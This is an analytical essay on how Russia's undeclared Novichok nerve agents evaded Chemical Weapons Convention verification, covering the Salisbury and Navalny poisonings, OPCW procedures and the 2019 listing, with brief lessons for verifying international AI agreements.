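# The Novichok Poisonings: Major-Power Cheating under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Its Lessons for AI Agreements

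## What the Chemical Weapons Convention banned and what its inspectors could see before 2018

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which came into force in 1997, 193 states, including Russia, have agreed never to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty and sends the inspectors. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile, which had totalled 39,967 metric tons. Five months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, by putting a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed and that Russia had never declared. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

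Either the treaty had a gap, or its inspectors could not see what was happening, or nobody asked them to look. The answer matters for any agreement to limit advanced AI, which would also have to hold powerful states to rules they could break in secret.

### A ban by purpose, and lists for the inspectors

Much of the confusion about Novichoks comes from running together two parts of the treaty, its ban and its lists.

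The Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose chemical action on living things can kill, incapacitate or do permanent harm, whatever its origin or method of production. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps to types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as farming, industry, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It allows chlorine for treating water but bans it in an artillery shell. The ban also covers chemicals the negotiators had never heard of, if somebody makes them to poison people.

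The three lists of chemicals in the treaty's annex, called Schedules, have a narrower purpose. Under Article II, they identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". *Updating the CWC*, a 2020 article for the Arms Control Association by the chemist Stefano Costanzi and the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, describes Schedule 1 as covering chemicals with mainly military uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, with the bulk commercial ones in Schedule 3. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to the heaviest reporting and the closest inspection. A chemical on no Schedule escapes most of this reporting and inspection, but holding it as a weapon is just as illegal.

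A nerve agent made for an assassination has no permitted purpose, so whoever held it broke the letter of the treaty as well as its spirit. Costanzi and Koblentz make the same point about the years before the Novichoks were listed. This reading of the treaty predates the Salisbury poisoning. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), written by a panel of experts who advise the Director-General, had already stated that the general-purpose criterion "encompasses all potential candidate chemicals". *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, makes the common claim that Russia exploited "a well-known loophole" and so violated "the spirit of the treaty". That claim is wrong about the law and about half right about the practice.

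The duty to declare weapons does not depend on the Schedules either. Article III obliges a state to declare any chemical weapons it holds and the laboratories and test sites it has used since 1946 mainly to develop them. The declaration is due 30 days after the treaty takes effect for that state, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Britain relied on this duty in March 2018, when it accused Russia of having failed for many years to declare "chemical weapons development programmes dating from the 1970s". Alexander Kelle, an OPCW policy officer from 2013 to 2019, quotes the British statement in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the UN's disarmament institute. If the charge is right, Russia's declaration was false, and a gap in the Schedules would not excuse it.

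What the think tank has half right is that the everyday machinery of checking followed the lists, and there the Novichoks did fall through.

### What each step of verification could find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking that a party's declared activity follows the rules and checking that it has no undeclared activity. The split fits the CWC well. Declarations and routine inspections deal with declared activity, while the treaty relies mostly on requests for clarification and challenge inspections for undeclared activity.

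A declaration is a member's own report of its weapons, former weapons plants and development sites, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. It contains only what the member chooses to include, so nobody can detect an omission without another source of information.

In April 2011 the advisory board found that declarations could show little about Novichoks. Some of the structures published by then fell within a broad family entry in Schedule 2, and a plant making more than a tonne of these would have had to declare them. The OPCW's staff told the board they had no record of any such declaration, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011). The other structures were not on any schedule. Civilian plants that make unlisted organic chemicals file declarations under a residual heading but need not name the chemical,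 so the staff could not tell from the paperwork whether any of those plants was making a Novichok.

Size thresholds made the gap wider. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility does reach beyond Schedule 1. It also takes in plants that make any other chemical which could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. But it leaves out plants that can make less than one tonne. Even for Schedule 1 chemicals there is a floor: Costanzi and Koblentz note that laboratories making under 100 grams a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, need not declare the work. These are sensible numbers if the worry is an army. Kelle points out that the states negotiating most of the text in the 1980s wanted above all to restrain war between states, and a programme for killing individuals has no need of a plant on that scale. (A small plant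 that makes a weapon is still illegal. It is only much less likely to show up.)

The next step is routine inspection, in which inspectors go to declared sites and compare what they find with what the member reported. The September 2017 confirmation came from such inspections, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but it covered only the declared stockpile. Counting every declared shell in Russia would not have revealed a laboratory that Russia had left out of its declaration.

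Inspectors would also have had trouble recognising a Novichok if they had come across one. From September 2006 OPCW teams analysed samples on site at Schedule 2 plants, averaging two or three samples in the 96 hours allowed for an inspection. The advisory board's 2012 report found that teams could not test for chemicals outside the Schedules without sending samples to one of 22 approved laboratories, which the OPCW had never done. The board called this "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons". Its chair, Stefan Mogl of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, repeated the warning to the treaty's review conference the following spring. He attributed the problem partly to the OPCW's reference library of chemical data, because inspectors may miss other toxic chemicals if the library holds only scheduled ones (Mogl 2013, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in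 Science and Technology*). Mogl asked members to prepare for a case, like the Salisbury poisoning five years later, in which there is evidence of a chemical attack but nobody can find a listed chemical.

Under Article IX of the Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for clarification. If asked directly, the other state must answer within 10 days with enough information to settle the doubt. The member can also go through the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 elected members, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may ask for more and may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to review the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the member can request a special session of all the parties. This procedure can expose a contradiction or put an evasive answer on record,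 but it doesn't give anyone access to a suspected site. The experts examine only information that others already have, and the suspected state writes its own replies.

The convention provides for challenge inspections, which are powerful on paper. Any member may demand an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of its whole membership (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that vote. The accused state's friends therefore can't block an inspection just by withholding their consent, as they usually can in international bodies, and would have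 to assemble a very large majority against it.

No challenge inspection has ever taken place.

The terms of Article IX are probably part of the reason. The requesting state has to say where to look and hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The inspected state must give access, but it may shield sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to the treaty, and may propose something short of full access. A small laboratory is easy to clear out. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can cite a clean report, and the Council may consider charging the accuser for the cost if it decides that the request was an abuse. Kelle puts more weight on the politics, and asks whether using the procedure would achieve anything beyond "intensifying existing tensions". Both explanations seem right, and they reinforce each other, because a first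 request becomes a more hostile act the longer the procedure goes unused.

So before 2018 the treaty allowed inspections of an undeclared Novichok site, but there was no established practice of carrying them out. An inspection would also have required someone who knew where the site was and was willing to reveal it.

### How the Novichoks stayed off the lists

"Novichok" is Russian for "newcomer". Costanzi and Koblentz describe it as an umbrella name for several families of nerve agents from a Cold War programme called Foliant. Former Soviet weapons scientists say the work began in the 1970s at Shikhany, a branch of the state institute for organic chemistry and the Soviet Union's main centre for chemical weapons research. Russia has always denied researching or producing the agents.

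Most public knowledge of the programme comes from Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who worked in it and became a whistleblower. In 1993 Russia put him on trial for disclosing state secrets. The Russian investigative outlet Proekt quotes a letter from April of that year in which the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, objected to the early release of information about weapons development sites and their work. At the Executive Council in April 2018, however, the Russian Federation (2018) called Novichok a "fabricated name". The prosecution does not prove every detail of Mirzayanov's disclosures, and the quoted passage concerns facilities rather than a particular agent. Still, it is hard to see what secret the state was protecting if there was no programme.

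Mirzayanov described the programme in an American volume in 1995, and in December 2008 he published a book, *State Secrets*, that included chemical structures. In May 2018, TASS's *Former Soviet chemist linked Novichok with Russia for political reasons* reported the Russian foreign ministry's view that an American handbook had already printed formulas in 2007, and that the OPCW had noticed Mirzayanov's book but taken no action. Kelle agrees that several publications included structures, but found that they contradicted one another and that none gave data for checking its claims.

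Governments had more information than readers of handbooks did. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew of Foliant and the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to bring the agents into the CWC negotiations, for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agent to anyone who might want one. Their article cites no document for this, so the claim rests on their standing as specialists. Some other evidence supports it. In its 2019 yearbook, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites a Pentagon proliferation report of January 2001 alongside Mirzayanov's writings. WikiLeaks' *Cable 09STATE32931*, a leaked American message from 2009, told delegates dealing with the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, to avoid "any substantive discussion" of Mirzayanov's book. The cable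 shows that American officials wanted other governments to avoid the subject a few months after the book came out, though it does not reveal what Washington knew.

The advisory board took it up anyway in 2011. Members noted that nobody had confirmed Mirzayanov's claims and that no peer-reviewed work had tested them. They advised the OPCW to learn more about such chemicals so that it could help member states, which was more than the indifference that TASS describes. But the silence left the board with only open literature to work from. In 2012 it reported that it had too little peer-reviewed information for a technical assessment, and in 2013 Mogl told the review conference that the board could not comment on whether Novichoks existed. The board made no specific recommendation to amend the Schedules, although some observers had proposed it. Kelle found much the same position in 2018. The notable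 exception to the lack of published data was a 2016 paper by scientists at an OPCW-approved laboratory. It gave analytical data on a single compound that they called a Novichok, but nobody could verify the name.

The board's caution was reasonable on the evidence it had. The states best able to supply better evidence had reasons to withhold it. One of those reasons was good, because a public list of nerve agents is also a guide for anyone looking for a new one. An inspection system built on lists can check only for chemicals that its members are willing to name in public. The Schedules stayed unchanged from 1997 until June 2020, two years after Salisbury.

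## The Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings of 2018 and the evidence against Russia

Sergei Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason, and in 2010 Russia pardoned him and let him go to Britain in a prisoner exchange. He lived in Salisbury under his own name. On the afternoon of 4 March 2018, he and his daughter Yulia, who had flown in from Moscow the day before, collapsed on a bench in the city centre. Nick Bailey, a detective sergeant who went to Skripal's house, also fell ill, but all three survived.

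Almost four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, what looked like a boxed bottle of Nina Ricci perfume. It contained the same nerve agent. Both fell gravely ill on 30 June. Rowley survived, but Sturgess, who was 44 and had no connection with Skripal, died on 8 July.

The OPCW identified the nerve agent, but the case that Russia made it and Russian officers used it rests almost entirely on British evidence.

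### What the OPCW tested

Within days of the first poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW staff collect and test samples at a member's request. The visit took inspectors only to the scene of the crime, unlike a challenge inspection of a Russian site. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down, near Salisbury, had already identified the agent, so the visit served as an independent check on its finding.

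The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), dated 12 April, describes the procedure. The main team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. It checked the three patients' official photo identification, took their blood, and collected samples from places where contamination probably remained. It kept everything under chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample. The team also obtained portions of the samples that the British had taken earlier. Testing these showed whether Porton Down had analysed its material correctly. The team's own samples guarded against the possibility that Britain had supplied doctored ones. The material went to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands and then to four approved laboratories.

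Their results from the blood and site samples confirmed the British identification. The agent contained almost no impurities. The public summary leaves out the agent's name and structure, which are in a classified report available to every member state, including Russia.

OPCW staff returned for the Amesbury case from 15 to 18 July and again on 13 August. They took blood from Rowley, attended the post-mortem on Sturgess and collected tissue, and again obtained portions of the British samples. On the August visit they sampled the contents of the bottle, which police had found in Rowley's flat. This time two approved laboratories analysed the samples. The OPCW's second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), issued in September, reported the same chemical as in Salisbury, at 97–98% purity in the bottle.

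The identification seems about as firm as it could be. But the OPCW did not establish where the agent was made or who used it, and Britain had not asked it to. Porton Down's scientists had not verified the precise source either, as their chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, acknowledged in April 2018. The OPCW also could not tell whether the two poisonings involved the same batch. Chemists compare batches by their impurities, but the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather, and nobody knew how the bottle had been stored. Nor could the OPCW determine the quantity used. Its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, gave a newspaper an estimate in May 2018, which his spokesman had to correct.

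### Britain's allies act first

Theresa May, then prime minister, told Parliament on 12 March that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. She argued that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of its nerve agent. She gave Moscow until the end of the next day to explain. Russia invoked the CWC's ten-day limit for clarifications and demanded samples.

Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March. Within two weeks more than twenty other countries had followed, including the United States, which expelled 60, and the total had passed 150. Russia expelled diplomats in return. In August the US State Department formally determined that Russia had used a chemical weapon in breach of international law, which triggered sanctions under a 1991 US law. The 2019 US report on treaty compliance, republished by Iran Watch (2019), refers without qualification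 to "Russia's CW use in Salisbury".

Most of the expulsions came before the OPCW had published anything and months before the police named a suspect. Britain's allies acted on intelligence that London shared with them and on their general view of Russia. Their agreement mattered politically, but it is weak as independent evidence because much of it was probably based on the same British material. The American finding has the same weakness, at least for anyone who cannot see the intelligence behind it.

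A little of that intelligence became public. On 13 April Mark Sedwill, the national security adviser, wrote to NATO's secretary-general that Russia had continued to produce and stockpile small quantities of Novichoks in the 2000s. Outsiders could not check this claim, which bears directly on whether Russia's declaration to the OPCW was false.

### The three travellers

The police evidence is much easier to examine. Most of it came out in public hearings in 2024, during the inquiry into Sturgess's death chaired by Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) sets out the evidence at length.

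Three men flew from Moscow to London on 2 March 2018 under the names Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. Hughes was sure that these were aliases for Aleksandr Mishkin, Anatoliy Chepiga and Denis Sergeev. In old visa applications, Petrov and Boshirov had each sent the Dutch authorities a bank letter, and the two letters showed the same account number and the same balance to the kopek. Somebody using Boshirov's name had sent money to a Vladimir Chepiga whose date of birth matched the one Boshirov gave for his father. Photographs also show Boshirov at the 2017 wedding of General Andrey Averyanov's daughter. Averyanov has been publicly reported to be the commander of the GRU's Unit 29155.

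Petrov and Boshirov took the train to Salisbury on both 3 and 4 March. Cameras recorded parts of four walks they took from the station towards Skripal's neighbourhood. Around noon on 4 March, they were out of camera view near his road for 16 minutes. They flew back to Moscow that night.

No camera covered the house, so investigators had to work out the time of the attack from the contamination. The outside handle of the front door had by far the highest levels. A friend of Skripal's had closed that door on Saturday evening without ill effect, and things Skripal touched indoors that night, such as the television remote control and his bedside light switch, were clean. Both Skripals used the handle when they left for lunch on Sunday at about 13:30. Somebody must therefore have applied the agent between those times, and the two men were nearby during that period.

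The most direct physical link is the slight traces of the same Novichok that investigators found in the men's London hotel room in May. The men never returned to that room after Salisbury, so the traces suggest that they had the agent before the attack. However, the laboratory also found slight contamination on the outside of the machine that shook the hotel swabs. An expert testified that this contamination could not have reached the swabs, which were in sealed jars, and Hughes accepted this as more likely than not. Fingerprints and DNA from Skripal's house added nothing of value.

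Together, this evidence makes a strong circumstantial case against Russia. It also rules out May's alternative, that Russia had lost control of its nerve agent, because theft by an individual or a criminal gang would not explain why two GRU officers with false papers were outside Skripal's house. The case is weaker on how the bottle got to Amesbury. Rowley often searched bins for things to sell, but he gave several accounts of finding the bottle, and nobody knows where it had been since March. Hughes said the "least improbable explanation" was that Skripal's attackers had left it behind.

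Prosecutors charged Petrov and Boshirov in September 2018 and Fedotov later, but no court has tried any of them. Officials wrote to Petrov and Boshirov through the Russian embassy in 2021 about taking part in the inquest, and got no reply.

### What the Inquiry found

Hughes published his report in December 2025. He used the word "sure" only where he was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of a criminal court. He made his other findings on the balance of probabilities.

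He was sure that Russia's declaration under the CWC "was incomplete and that it possessed Novichoks in 1997", and that it still had them in 2018. He based this on the accounts of Vil Mirzayanov and two other Soviet-era scientists, the intelligence in Sedwill's letter, and evidence he heard in closed session. This is the most important finding for the treaty because it means Russia was already in breach when the OPCW confirmed in 2017 that the declared stockpile had been destroyed.

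Hughes was also sure that the agent in both towns came from one batch and that Russia had made it. The public evidence for both points is weaker than his certainty suggests. The OPCW had been unable to match the batches, so the match depends on later British tests, which found it "highly likely". Hughes attributed the OPCW's failure to match them to strict time limits, but the OPCW itself had blamed the condition of the samples. According to expert evidence, a good modern laboratory could perhaps make the agent, but would struggle to reach the same purity, or to work safely, without a state's facilities. That points to a government but does not show which one. Hughes concluded that it was Russia from all the evidence, including who had used the agent and what he had heard in private. His conclusion seems right, but it rests much more on detective work and intelligence than on chemistry.

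Hughes concluded that members of the GRU carried out the attack, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025), a summary by barristers instructed in the case. He also concluded that the operation "must have been authorised at the highest level by President Putin", as quoted in The Spectator Australia's *Putin 'morally responsible' for Salisbury novichok poisoning* (2025). He was more tentative about the motive, calling a public demonstration of Russian power "the most likely analysis", according to Newswav's *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of 'Russian power'*. Britain responded by sanctioning the entire GRU, according to DW.

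The Inquiry is the best single source on the case. Hughes heard 40 witnesses, tested Russia's explanations one by one and also rejected some British claims. But it was a British inquiry, part of its evidence remains secret, and the accused did not take part. By law it could not rule on anyone's criminal or civil liability.

### Russia's answers

Russia denies any connection with the attack. Its London embassy has argued in documents from 2019, 2020 and 2023 that Britain staged the poisoning to discredit Russia. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, suggested in March 2018 that the motive might be Britain's difficulties over Brexit.

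Hughes was sure that Britain had not staged the poisonings, mainly because of the timetable. To frame the two travellers, British officials would have had to know that the men were going to Salisbury, which nobody could have learned before the Saturday morning. The nerve agent went onto the door on the Sunday, and officials could not have known that the men would come back that day. The plot would also have required the men to walk into Skripal's neighbourhood four times of their own accord.

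Petrov and Boshirov told the Russian channel RT in September 2018 that they were tourists who had come to see the cathedral and nearby sights, and that snow had cut short their first visit. Some of this fits the footage, since they went towards the cathedral for about half an hour on the Sunday. But their account does not fit their walks towards Skripal's house. They also claimed to be partners in a small business selling fitness supplements, while their visa papers list various other jobs. Hughes called parts of the story "ludicrous".

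Russian officials have also pointed to Porton Down, which makes small amounts of chemical agents for defensive research and could have held a Novichok. Hughes assumed for the sake of argument that the agent was available in Britain. Holding it for protective work would have been legal, and would not make the staging theory any more workable. Lavrov raised a more technical objection, that one of the OPCW's laboratories had detected a chemical not found in Russian nerve agents. Marc-Michael Blum, who headed the OPCW's laboratory at the time, explained that the OPCW had added that chemical itself as a marker.

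A few of the embassy's complaints were fair, though they have no bearing on who poisoned the Skripals. Hughes agreed that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had overstated Vladimir Putin's words when he wrote that Putin made a televised threat against traitors in 2010. Hughes also found the embassy partly right that Johnson had misdescribed a Russian law on operations abroad.

Russia's most reasonable-sounding demand was for a joint investigation. It proposed this to the OPCW's Executive Council on 4 April 2018 and lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. British diplomats called the proposal perverse because it would have made the suspect an investigator. Hughes similarly argued that giving Russia the samples it requested would have risked interference or misrepresentation, and he considered the OPCW's independent analysis the best evidence of what they contained. His answer is good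 on the agent's identity but less complete on its origin, which the OPCW never examined.

### The power to name a culprit

In 2015, the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. After Salisbury, Britain and its partners called a special session of all the CWC's members for June 2018. It was the first at a member's request since 2002, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

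According to SIPRI, the members adopted the British draft on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, after defeating five amendments. No state has a veto in that forum, and a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough to adopt a decision. The adopted text, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), orders the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. For attacks elsewhere, it allows the Director-General to provide experts to help identify those responsible, but only if the state investigating an attack on its own territory asks. In the same decision, the members condemned the use of a nerve agent in Salisbury and noted that Britain had identified it as a Novichok, but they did not name Russia.

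The Russian Embassy in Nepal wrote in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that Russia "categorically objects" to the decision, and called such initiatives an attempt to politicise the OPCW. In November Russia, Iran, China and Syria tried to reverse it. The other members "overwhelmingly rejected" the attempt, in the British government's words, and voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included money for the Syrian work.

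Britain does not appear to have used the new power. Rowley and Sturgess fell ill three days after the vote, and on 13 July Britain asked the OPCW for help under the older provision for technical assistance, but only to identify the substance. Timing may explain part of this, because the Director-General had until November to propose how the new arrangements would work, and by then British prosecutors had charged two men. Using the new power would also have meant showing the OPCW some of the intelligence behind the case. However, an OPCW finding against Russia would have been harder to dismiss as British propaganda.

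A more serious limit is that, outside Syria, the decision lets only the state where the attack took place ask for help in naming the culprit. A government that poisons someone on its own soil can therefore prevent the OPCW from naming the culprit by not asking.

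## The 2019 listing of Novichoks, the poisoning of Navalny and the response up to 2026

While the OPCW's members argued over who could name a culprit, they also considered adding the Novichoks to the Schedules. They reached agreement on this more easily, but it still took time.

### Twenty-seven months to change a list

On 4 April 2018, a month after the Salisbury poisoning, Guatemala raised the idea of listing Novichoks in a statement to the Executive Council. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. According to Kelle, these governments had not understood that only a formal proposal from a member state could start the process. The first such proposal came on 16 October 2018, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1.

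Russia submitted a rival package of five groups of chemicals on 30 November. Two of the groups overlapped with the families in the Western proposal, even though Russia had told the Council in April that "Novichok" was a fabricated name.

On 14 January 2019 the Council approved the Western proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Any member could object within 90 days of each decision. On 9 April Russia objected to the approval of the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all members.

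Russia eventually dropped the disputed group. It also wanted to merge everything else into a single amendment, but the Western sponsors refused. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the two proposals as separate decisions, by consensus and with one fall of the gavel. According to an eyewitness report by CBW Events, the proceedings were over in seconds and spontaneous applause followed.

The amendment needed no ratification. Under the treaty, it took effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General's formal notice of 10 December, and the OPCW (2019) gave the date as 7 June 2020. Britain's ambassador gave the same date in a speech to the Council, which also confirmed that the new entries cover the Salisbury agent (Wilson, in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Kelle's date of 20 June seems to be a mistake. The amendment was adopted almost 21 months after the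 Salisbury poisoning and took effect 27 months after it.

Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation". It probably helped that the amendment accused nobody. Russia could vote to list these chemicals without admitting that it had made them, and it also got most of its own package onto the list.

### What the listing added

The treaty had banned Novichoks as weapons since 1997, though headlines such as TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* suggested that they had been legal until the 2019 listing. The listing changed what members had to report and what inspectors could routinely check.

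*Use of novichok agents*, McLeish's section of SIPRI's yearbook, describes the new duties. A state that runs or plans a small-scale production plant for the listed chemicals must describe the plant to the OPCW and give its location. It must also report other facilities that hold the chemicals for protective, medical or research work. For those other facilities that were already operating, the first declaration was due within 30 days of the listing's entry into force, with inspections to follow as soon as possible.

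The OPCW's scientific advisers had warned years earlier that inspectors might miss a chemical absent from their reference library, and the listing also helped with this problem. Kelle reports that the OPCW has since added checked data on some of the new chemicals to its database. This may matter more than the declarations, because a government that has hidden a nerve agent for decades is unlikely to declare it just because it is now listed, but better reference data helps laboratories identify the agent after somebody uses it.

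### An agent on no list

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the listing took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. The plane made an emergency landing in Omsk, where the head physician announced a working diagnosis of "metabolic disorder". On 22 August Navalny was flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin. Doctors there diagnosed poisoning by a cholinesterase inhibitor, a broad class of chemicals that includes nerve agents. On 2 September Germany announced "unequivocal proof" of a Novichok, and French and Swedish laboratories later confirmed the finding.

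On 4 September, Germany asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. It gave the team a narrower task than Britain had in Salisbury. The team could work only with samples from Navalny's body, and Germany shared no other information. On 6 September the team checked his identity, watched hospital staff take blood and urine, and took custody of the samples. Two approved laboratories then analysed them.

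The OPCW published its summary (S/1906/2020) on 6 October. The laboratories had found a cholinesterase inhibitor that resembled chemicals in two of the entries added to Schedule 1 that June but was not itself listed in any Schedule. The summary does not use the word "Novichok" (OPCW documents generally do not), and the details are in a classified report.

So the first change ever made to the Schedules did not cover the next Novichok to be used. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Masterson, 2020) notes that Gregory Koblentz had explained in a journal article in September 2019, two months before the conference adopted the amendment, that the new entries would leave out some Novichoks. Masterson adds that the omitted agents were technically not subject to declaration and destruction. That is true of routine reporting, but any agent held as a weapon must still be declared and destroyed.

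No public evidence suggests that the poisoners chose an unlisted agent to get around the new rules, and they would have gained little by doing so. The agent was just as illegal as a listed one, routine inspections don't reach secret stocks of either kind, and the laboratories still detected it.

Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, "will ever be complete". Drafters can make a list broader. Some entries in the Schedules cover a single chemical, while others cover a whole family with no limit on its size. But every entry has a boundary, and a chemist can look for something just outside it. The general-purpose criterion has no such boundary, but somebody has to judge what a chemical is for. The treaty needs both, and the list can't replace the ban.

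### The evidence on who poisoned him

The OPCW identified the substance in Navalny's body but not who poisoned him. Most of the public evidence about who did it came from journalists.

In December 2020 the investigative network Bellingcat, with CNN, Der Spiegel and The Insider, published an investigation and a timeline of movements and phone calls. They concluded that a secret unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that specialised in poisons had shadowed Navalny on trips around Russia since 2017, and they identified seven of its members. Later that month Bellingcat released an account of a 49-minute phone call in which Navalny, posing as an aide to the head of Russia's Security Council, questioned one of the seven, Konstantin Kudryavtsev. According to Bellingcat, Kudryavtsev named two colleagues as the main perpetrators and described going to Omsk to treat Navalny's clothes.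 The FSB called the recording a "planned provocation" that would have been impossible without foreign intelligence services.

The recording got most of the attention, but the travel and phone data are probably better evidence, because they don't depend on what one man told a stranger on the phone. Nobody has tested the recording or the data the way Lord Hughes tested the police evidence on Salisbury. France and Germany argued mainly by elimination, saying there was "no other plausible explanation" than Russian responsibility. Their argument is fairly convincing, because Navalny was inside Russia when he fell ill, the poison was a kind of nerve agent that the Soviet state had developed, and poison specialists from the security service had apparently been following him.

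Russia denied that Navalny had been poisoned. On 27 August the authorities said their preliminary checks had found no evidence of a crime, and the Omsk region's chief toxicologist said tests there had shown no cholinesterase inhibitor. On 7 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was not developing chemical weapons and was complying fully with the treaty. The Omsk result is hard to reconcile with those of three national laboratories and the two that worked for the OPCW. An error or a false report in Omsk seems much more likely than five laboratories all detecting an inhibitor that was not there.

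### Questions, a cancelled visit and no inspection

Russia was the first to use the treaty's formal procedure. On 23 September 2020 it invoked Article IX to demand that Germany hand over all its information on the case within ten days, including test results and samples (Interfax, *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*).

On 1 October Russia also asked the OPCW to consider sending staff to work with Russian experts. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied the next day that a team could go at short notice, and asked what expertise Russia wanted. The two sides exchanged letters until late December, but Russia wrote on 16 December that it did not want the visit to go ahead, and it never took place. Russia also did not ask the OPCW to help identify the culprit, a request that only Russia could have made in this case.

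On 5 October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put four questions to Russia under Article IX, a procedure Russia had urged Britain to use over Salisbury in March 2018. Russia replied within two days with a long compilation of documents and accused France, Germany, Sweden and Britain of misusing the treaty for political ends. At that year's conference, the United Kingdom (2021) complained that the reply "made no attempt to answer the four questions". A group of 55 members repeated the request but took no further action.

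Any of these states could have gone further and demanded a challenge inspection of a site in Russia, but none did. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who poisoned Navalny, and expects that demanding one would have raised tensions.

An inspection also faced practical difficulties. Months after the attack, there was no obvious place to inspect. In October 2020 Bellingcat had named two institutes, one of them a military medical institute in St Petersburg, as the leaders of a continuing Novichok programme. That gave governments a possible target, but it also warned Russia where inspectors might go. The military medical institute could also say that any nerve agent found there was for protective research, which the treaty allows. These are good reasons to expect an inspection to find little, but they would apply to almost any small, secret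 programme. A member that accepts them has therefore more or less given up on the treaty's strongest tool against such programmes.

### The second Navalny case

Navalny returned to Russia after his treatment, and the authorities imprisoned him. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes.

Two years later, on 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Navalny's body. Their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) calls the presence of the toxin "conclusively confirmed" and poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death. The five countries blame Russia because he died in its custody and the state had the means, motive and opportunity to poison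 him.

If the toxin was present, the case that the Russian state was responsible is stronger than in 2020, because a prison controls who can reach a prisoner. But outsiders have less reason to trust the laboratory evidence. In 2020 an OPCW team watched hospital staff take the samples and sent them to laboratories it chose. In 2026 the public had only a statement by five governments, which does not describe how they obtained the samples or who had held them since Navalny's death.

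Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the "absurd insinuations". According to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, he also argued that epibatidine falls outside the CWC, so the OPCW could not consider it. Russia holds that toxins belong only under the separate treaty on biological weapons. The argument is poor because the CWC covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin. Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, thanked the Director-General for confirming that epibatidine falls within the treaty. The dispute still shows another benefit of listing chemicals, since Russia could hardly have raised this objection about one in Schedule 1.

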